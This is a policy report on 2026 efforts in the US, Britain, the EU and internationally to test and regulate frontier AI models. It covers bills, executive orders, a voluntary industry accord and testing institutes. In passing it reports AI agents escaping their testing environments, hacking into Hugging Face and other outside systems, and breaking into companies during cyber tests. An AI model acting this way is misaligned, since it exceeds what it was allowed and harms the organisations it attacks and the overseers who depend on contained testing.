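In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, it would put CAISI into law, authorise $100 million a year for it, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. The $100 million falls within the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of what a competent government tester costs to run.

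The sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations" to check the largest developers. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks, and would also report serious incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could help enforce them, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

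The bill does not require a government test before release, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Commerce would have struggled to show that Amazon's finding about Fable 5 met that definition, though it could still have used its export powers.

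The bill is weaker on the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions, yet that official must write the rules for developers' safety frameworks and for the verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. ARI also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

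The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing models.

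Meanwhile, senators were negotiating stronger measures. Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed giving the government power to block releases of unsafe models and letting companies challenge its decisions in federal court. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would also owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Three days later, she reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products, though her sources could not say what steps would count as reasonable.

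Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. In October she set out six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Other senators proposed a narrower measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

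An unsigned paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from the rules for nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to models and facilities. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks in military AI could face civil liability. The scale would help define adequate care, and without a definition the duty of care under discussion in the Senate means little. But six months is very short, given how unsure METR was about Anthropic's thresholds. The paper does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release.

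| Proposal | Who would check models | Power over releases | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Independent licensing body | Licence required | Never became a full bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Energy Department | No release without taking part | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Emergency suspension | Sent to two House committees |
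| Senate talks, September 2026 | Government auditors | Block, subject to court challenge | No text published as of mid-September |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | National laboratories | Compulsory testing | Principles for a bill |
| *A Safety and Security Framework*, November 2026 | Federal examiners inside developers | Not specified | Policy paper |

### The fight over state laws

Nearly every federal proposal raises the question of preemption, or whether federal law should override state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. California and New York do not test models before release or license them, so a weak federal law could remove their disclosure rules and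 replace them with little.

Developers want one set of rules. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework must replace state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue for national rules because frontier AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is the better one for testing, because each of the fifty states could run its own disclosure law, though expensively, but could hardly set up its own classified test for nuclear risks.

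Members of both parties object to preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The milder June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and left laws about their use in place, according to ArcaMax. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, still called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

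Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte then narrowed their bill's preemption of state law to the catastrophic risks it covers. Trahan's office reported that this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. But in September Public Knowledge also signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), asking Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules. The signatories, of whom there were at least 18, also wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

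ARI's blueprint offers a workable compromise. A developer that met a federal requirement would also satisfy a state requirement covering the same conduct, as long as the federal one was at least as protective. Developers would avoid duplicate paperwork, but states could still demand more, so there would not be the single national ceiling that many developers want.

### Other explanations for inaction

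The preemption dispute delays bills, but it cannot fully explain why Congress has not acted, because narrower preemption brought the FRONTIER Act new supporters without getting it a quick committee vote. Congress also had little time. Rozen reported on 11 September that the House would sit for only one week before the November elections and the Senate for three. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

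Trump was a larger obstacle. On 14 September he said that existing powers were already adequate, which suggested to Rozen that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Senators have less reason to spend scarce time on a compromise that the president may veto. But his opposition doesn't explain the failures of 2023 and 2024, when President Biden supported testing. The dangers were more speculative then, and each party controlled one house of Congress.

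Committee rivalry probably played a smaller part. Cantwell had to comment from outside the main talks, even though she was her party's senior member on the responsible committee. But in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) presented her concerns as being about how far the bill should go. Rivalry alone would have given her a reason to keep testing at the Commerce Department, which her committee oversees. She wanted the Energy Department's laboratories to do it, so her disagreement seems to have been about the substance of the bill.

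The effect of industry money is harder to assess, and no public evidence shows that donations stopped a particular bill. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Even members of Congress who received none of this money could see that they might be targeted for supporting regulation. But Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote went against what much of the industry wanted.

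Even the people writing the bills feared losing to China. Thune promised limits on AI that would not harm America's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race". In May, Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for postponing the executive order on testing. This fear probably caused delay mainly through Trump, since the senators in the talks thought they could accommodate it.

### What voters told pollsters

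Most Americans support regulating AI in polls, so public opposition is not the obstacle. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

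The Gallup question is more informative because it includes a drawback. The question in the Future of Life Institute's May poll of Republicans, as Kahn describes it, was about blocking models that threaten national security, which few people would oppose. It is harder to decide whether officials should be able to block a model when experts disagree about the threat, as they did over Fable 5. Kahn also gives no sample size for the May poll.

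None of these surveys shows how much people care about the subject when they vote. In November 2026 the newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A legislator could therefore ignore an 80 per cent majority with little electoral risk.

### After the November 2026 elections

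Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety ones well, which should make other members of Congress less afraid of the industry groups.

The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, so tests at the national laboratories may become the starting point for a new Senate bill. Some Republicans are interested too. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety, announced on 19 November, are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

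A bill would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Seven House Republicans are far fewer than an override would require. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A bargain is possible, since Trump has pressed for federal law to preempt state AI rules and many Democrats want compulsory testing. But the more state laws a bill would preempt, the stricter the testing Democrats and advocacy groups will want, and Trump has not said how much he would accept.

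The new majority can investigate without his agreement. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas. Committees could demand the administration's unpublished testing framework and the technical evaluation behind the June order against Anthropic.

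## What became of the White House plans in 2026

While Congress debated its bills, Trump called off the signing of one executive order on testing and signed a milder one. His officials then wrote a testing framework and drafted an order for an industry-run regulator, and in September he agreed to a one-page pact with six companies. By early December the White House had still not announced a standing body to test frontier models before release.

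### The cancelled signing and the order of 2 June

Sacks delayed the first version in May with a single call to Trump on the morning of the signing ceremony, according to a Politico report relayed by The Next Web. Trump signed the revised text, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and had added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

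Trump seems to have shortened a review that was already voluntary. The Next Web says the review went from mandatory to voluntary, but that looks wrong, because BGR lists no such difference and Sacks complained in May that a voluntary scheme would work like licensing in practice.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model of any size or cost becomes a "covered frontier model" when the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides that it has reached the threshold. Because the process is classified, the public cannot work out which models qualify. The benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so a model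 that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This access period ends before the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no such period for a developer that releases a model straight to the public. The developer and the government would choose the partners together, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for doing so and wants NIST to publish some.

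Developers can ignore all of this without penalty, and the order sets no consequence for a model that does badly. Under one clause, nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing. Another preserves agencies' existing powers, which is why Lutnick could use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Under a third, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

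The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. For example, it required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, but the department had not specifically asked for funds for one in its 2027 budget.

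### The camps inside the administration

Officials disagreed about what AI policy should be and who should be in charge of it. Most of what is known about this disagreement comes from unnamed sources, including those in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, published the week after the June freeze.

Sacks had left his post by then, and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser who shared his views, was about to leave. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on their work, which included pushing for a federal law to override state AI laws. Sacks wanted to keep the government out of decisions about releasing models, and the most he would accept was a system of ratings like those for films.

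Bessent was the most senior supporter of a standing regulator. He worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Wiles, the chief of staff, took his concerns seriously. According to one of Axios' sources, banks and other companies trusted him as a "sober actor". But he had no direct responsibility for testing AI, so he could not set up a regulator from his own department.

Lutnick had the export powers. Some in the administration had thought he was losing influence, but the freeze gave him a central role again, and a senior official told Axios that he was "doing a great job". His letters worked much like licences, but it is less clear that he wanted a permanent licensing system, because Kessler, his export-control chief, had doubts about more regulation.

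The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the two were working closely together. Both accounts could be partly true. The June order did little to settle who had control, because it put three agencies jointly in charge of the framework and told them to consult Cairncross, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

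### Three heads for CAISI

CAISI had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it was in a weak position to settle these disputes. The administration dropped its first choice for director, Collin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. It then chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term who had spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In June Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit.

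Bennet (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that Fall had resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. Lutnick had sworn Raman in on 30 June (NIST, 2026), so he had led NIST, a large scientific agency, for only three weeks when he had to run CAISI as well.

The agencies had only 11 days left to finish the testing framework when news of Fall's resignation came out, and they still finished it almost on time. That suggests CAISI's director was not essential to the work. The June order also supports this, since it gives the NSA the final decision on covered models, mentions NIST only as one of the bodies to consult, and does not mention CAISI at all.

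CAISI's technical work continued despite the changes in leadership. Two days after the reports of Fall's departure, it published an assessment of Kimi K3 done jointly with the British institute. CAISI therefore seems to have had useful testers but little political protection. If a director can lose the job over a past employer, developers have reason to wonder whether CAISI's findings would stand if the White House disagreed with them.

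### The framework and the stalled draft

News of Bessent's plan for an industry-funded regulator broke on 17 July, while agencies were still working on the voluntary tests. For a few weeks, the administration was pursuing both the framework, which would let the government test models for hacking skills, and Bessent's regulator, which would review their safety more broadly.

The framework was due on Saturday 1 August, and a White House official announced on Monday 3 August that it was finished. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cyber tests. OpenAI had already reported the attack on Hugging Face. These disclosures increased the pressure on the White House, but they probably did not determine the date, because Trump had set the deadline in June.

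Developers learned more about the framework than the public did. Altman visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models, Rozen reported, and officials invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests on 4 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the start date for testing. There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, but they do not apply to the start date or to how officials would report results. In September CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

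Trump and Zuckerberg discussed the proposed regulator by phone in the week of 17 August. Politico's two unnamed sources gave different accounts of the call. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the proposal. The other source said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position, but wanted anyone appointed to the body to share the president's light-touch approach. This source also said Trump had called Zuckerberg, but according to The Next Web's headline, Zuckerberg called Trump. Meta declined to comment.

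Both accounts could be true, because Zuckerberg could have criticised the plan without asking Trump to drop it, but they suggest different aims. If the second source is right, Zuckerberg was preparing for a regulator and wanted its board to be sympathetic. Such a board could also weaken the regulator, but wanting one is hardly evidence that he stopped the plan.

At that point an administration official told Politico that two options remained, a body like FINRA and a ratings scheme like the one for films. Officials had drafted an executive order for the first. The draft called for a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models, two people who had seen it told The Information. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

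The stall was reported soon after the call, but Sacks was also attacking the plan in public that week, and officials had been arguing about it since July. No public evidence shows how much, if at all, each contributed to the stall.

### The September accord

In mid-September Trump said existing powers over AI were adequate. By then, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia after lunch with their executives.

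The companies promised "robust internal controls" and said they would work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Independent auditors would assess whether the systems worked as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text sets out four layers of checks, and that its demands include outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards.

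Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The accord relies on auditors and the companies' own boards, and none of its reported terms provides for a government test before release. The June order had offered developers a government tester.

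The June order deals with models that are about to be released. An advantage of the accord is that its internal controls could also apply to a model during development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor can persuade a board to fix a problem even if the findings stay private. But the public would not learn whether the board had done so, and a company that ignored its auditor would break no rule.

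Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Amazon's missing signature stands out because its warning about Fable 5 had set off the June freeze. Amodei, who signed, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with either view because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

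Trump was under pressure to do more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. On the day of the signing, Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into over the summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS.

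### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name an official to lead AI policy. On 4 October he instead announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent would also belong to it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The name followed an order for agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

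The Force answers to Trump and Wiles, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and other groups. Stan points out that it has no budget or legal authority of its own. Bessent's membership gives supporters of an industry regulator a voice in it. Clayton's background might too, since he used to chair the SEC, as Combs (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. He would know how a federal agency supervises FINRA, but he may not want to copy that arrangement for AI.

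Its members do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. An official who helps lead the government's work on AI was therefore investigating METR, one of the few experienced outside testers. If METR or another evaluator expected an investigation whenever a test went wrong, it might avoid the most realistic tests. On the other hand, nobody else in the administration had publicly used legal powers to find out how the escapes happened.

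The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began on 16 October, the date of that report, they end on 13 February 2027. Until then, developers can still submit models under the June order and their agreements with CAISI, but no federal rule requires it.

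### Why the plans did not produce a regulator

Lobbying has left the most visible evidence. Sacks's call came on the morning of a signing. Politico reports that private calls with Trump had become an informal part of policymaking and could slow plans officials had already developed. The review period also shrank after industry officials objected to it.

The companies also wanted different things. Google had proposed an industry regulator, while OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for compulsory testing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, but OpenAI did not get the law it proposed. The industry officials who wanted a 14-day review did not get that either. As of August, none of the largest AI companies had publicly endorsed or opposed the White House's version of a regulator, though Anthropic's co-founder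 Jack Clark had posted favourably about the idea. Lobbying was probably more effective at stopping plans than at starting them, because a single call could postpone a signature, while creating a regulator required months of agreement.

Disputes between officials slowed the work but do not fully explain the delay. The same agencies finished the testing framework within two days of its deadline, even though Bessent and Cairncross were reportedly at odds and CAISI had only an acting director. Trump had signed an order requiring the framework but not one creating a regulator, so officials could keep arguing about whether there should be one.

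That makes Trump's reluctance the most convincing explanation. Both versions of the testing order were voluntary, as was the September accord, and on the day he signed the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology. His administration did intervene, taking Anthropic's models offline and delaying OpenAI's, but it avoided a standing rule that would bind both developers and officials. A dislike of licensing explains why the tests stayed voluntary. It explains the failure to create a voluntary industry body only if Trump also accepted Sacks's warning that such a body would become compulsory, and no one has reported that he did.

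A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation. Krishnan and Fall left over the summer, and Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was planning to leave. The government would have struggled to test every frontier model without them. But lawyers can write an executive order without model testers, and an industry-funded body would have paid for its own engineers, so if lack of staff had been the main obstacle, it should have made Bessent's plan more attractive.

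Doubts about the design are harder to assess as a cause of the delay. Politico points out that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas the AI version's main purpose would be to approve new models. In July it was also still unclear how Bessent's regulator would be funded and what tests it would use. These are good reasons to hesitate, but no official has publicly cited them. If the Force proposes a tester with a budget and published criteria by February, that will suggest that officials needed time to work out the details.

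## Testing bodies in other countries and the attempts at an international one

Britain's testers are well funded but have no legal backing. The European Union began enforcing its law, which carries real penalties, in August 2026, but it has few testers. Plans for an international body have so far led only to joint research and many speeches, partly because allied governments are unsure they want one run from Washington.

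### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, it was the first publicly backed institute of its kind, and the name change came with a team to study criminal misuse.

UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public supercomputers, according to its website. In June, CAISI had $15 million a year. Britain has also been more willing than the Trump administration to hire from AI developers, and UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI.

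Developers give UK AISI their unreleased models by agreement, and in the autumn that access seemed in doubt. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access". The talks succeeded, and the institute was soon testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not explain what had put the access at risk, but Britain evidently needed the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the developers.

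A law could give the institute a right of access. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government has moved slowly since. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and the minister did not commit to any (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned bills, did not include an AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

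Ministers then tried a less direct route, proposing an amendment in October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already well advanced in Parliament. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

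Smith is a critic of the clause, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it much more mildly, as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. The clause's effect will depend largely on the regulations that follow. If Smith is right that the power depends on who uses a model, it may not cover a new model that no essential service has bought yet, which is the kind of model pre-release tests are meant for.

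The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The same announcement mentioned £500 million of new money for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not give UK AISI's share.

A committee of MPs wants a more thorough law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models or halt their deployment. The MPs also point out that under voluntary cooperation, nothing guarantees action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. For now, Narayan can only ask developers to hold back a system. In October he told them "do not release the system" if they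 could not control the risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. The EU kept that date, but it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

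The Office can now demand documents from a developer and access to its models, evaluate those models, and order the developer to fix problems. It can also have a model taken off the market, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. But developers don't need approval from the Commission's AI Office to launch a general-purpose model, so a dangerous one could reach the public unless the Office had already noticed it and acted.

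The European Commission may not notice many problems. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Act lets the Commission bring in outside experts, which should help, but it would be competing for them with UK AISI and the developers.

On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, had already urged the Office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Yicai reports.

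### Asia, and a comparison with CAISI

Japan and South Korea both have AI safety institutes, but neither institute can stop the release of a model. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology, and it mostly writes guidance and helps with joint tests. The AI law that Japan passed in 2025 has no penalties. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research centre. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is stricter than Japan's. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce the models' risks and report to the science ministry. But the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would collect any fines.

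| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand documents and access |
| Power over release | None, though the Commerce Department has export controls | None | No approval needed to launch; can order restrictions or withdrawal |
| Money | $15 million a year | £66 million a year | EU budget; 36 staff in the evaluation unit |

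Anthropic wants the United States to have something close to a body with Britain's testers and the EU's powers, but nobody has built one. The British case suggests that funding is easier to get than legal authority, since UK AISI got its funding three years ago and its supporters are still waiting for a bill.

### The network of institutes

Testers in different countries now work together. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco, with representatives from all its members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

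The network's members agreed on a short statement about how to assess risks and ran a first joint test on Llama 3.1, which Meta had released four months earlier. The test mainly showed that small differences in method could noticeably change a model's score. This matters because two governments can't accept each other's test results if the same model passes in one country and fails in the other. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

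The network is a group for joint research and has no right to see a model before release. The tests that mattered most to a launch involved either two governments, as with Kimi K3, or one government and a developer.

### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June, five days after Lutnick's order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the leading AI developers at Évian in France. In a closed session, Amodei and Hassabis urged the leaders to form a US-led coalition to set rules for AI, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. A source told CNBC that Amodei wanted the coalition's members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China, as reported in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

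Altman suggested an international forum to agree on standards. He made the suggestion to leaders whose citizens had just lost access to two frontier models. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that countries and companies had been "coalescing" around the idea, and that common standards might help countries keep their access to such models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

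Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 crisis to coordinate their financial rules. It has no legal power over banks and relies on its members' regulators to carry out what they agree. Only the EU had anything like a regulator for frontier AI, so a similar board would have had few members able to enforce its standards.

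The G7 summit produced nine declarations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists commitments on children's safety and discussions of supply chains and incident sharing, but no testing body. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report on their safety practices, although it had been updated only a month earlier.

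Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that G7 leaders should accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable. The second condition is much harder for the G7 to meet, because each country would have to make the standards enforceable in its own law.

### Altman's forum

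Altman said in February that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 1 July, he set out a fuller plan in the Financial Times for a US-led forum of government representatives, technical experts and others. The forum would agree on standards, analyse models' capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

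Axios reports that the forum would certify countries and companies as well as safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance. The IAEA does something similar to certifying a country when it reports whether a state has accounted for its nuclear material. For AI, certifying a country might mean confirming that its government made developers submit to tests and protected their models from theft.

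Some of this would be fairly easy to check. If a developer hands over a model, inspectors can run the agreed tests on it. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the version customers are using.

Undeclared models are the main problem for an international testing body. Nuclear inspectors compare a country's stocks with its records, put seals and cameras on equipment, and look for traces of uranium on surfaces. A large data centre is hard to hide, but as SiliconANGLE points out, outsiders can see very little of what happens inside one. Chips training a dangerous model look much like chips answering customers' questions. Public estimates of how much computation went into Anthropic's models were typically too high, even though Anthropic wasn't trying to hide anything.

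Better hardware, such as chips that securely record how people use them, might eventually help with verification. Narayan told Parliament that Britain would explore what its chip expertise could contribute. Until such hardware works, the forum would depend on whistleblowers and on inspectors inside the developers, an arrangement close to what Amodei proposed in September. Countries would also have to keep letting the inspectors in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

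The forum's main penalty, losing access to American models, also has a weakness, because a country could download a Chinese model instead. The threat would therefore work best on countries that already depend on American models. Many of those are US allies rather than the governments Altman would most need to restrain.

### Why other governments hesitate

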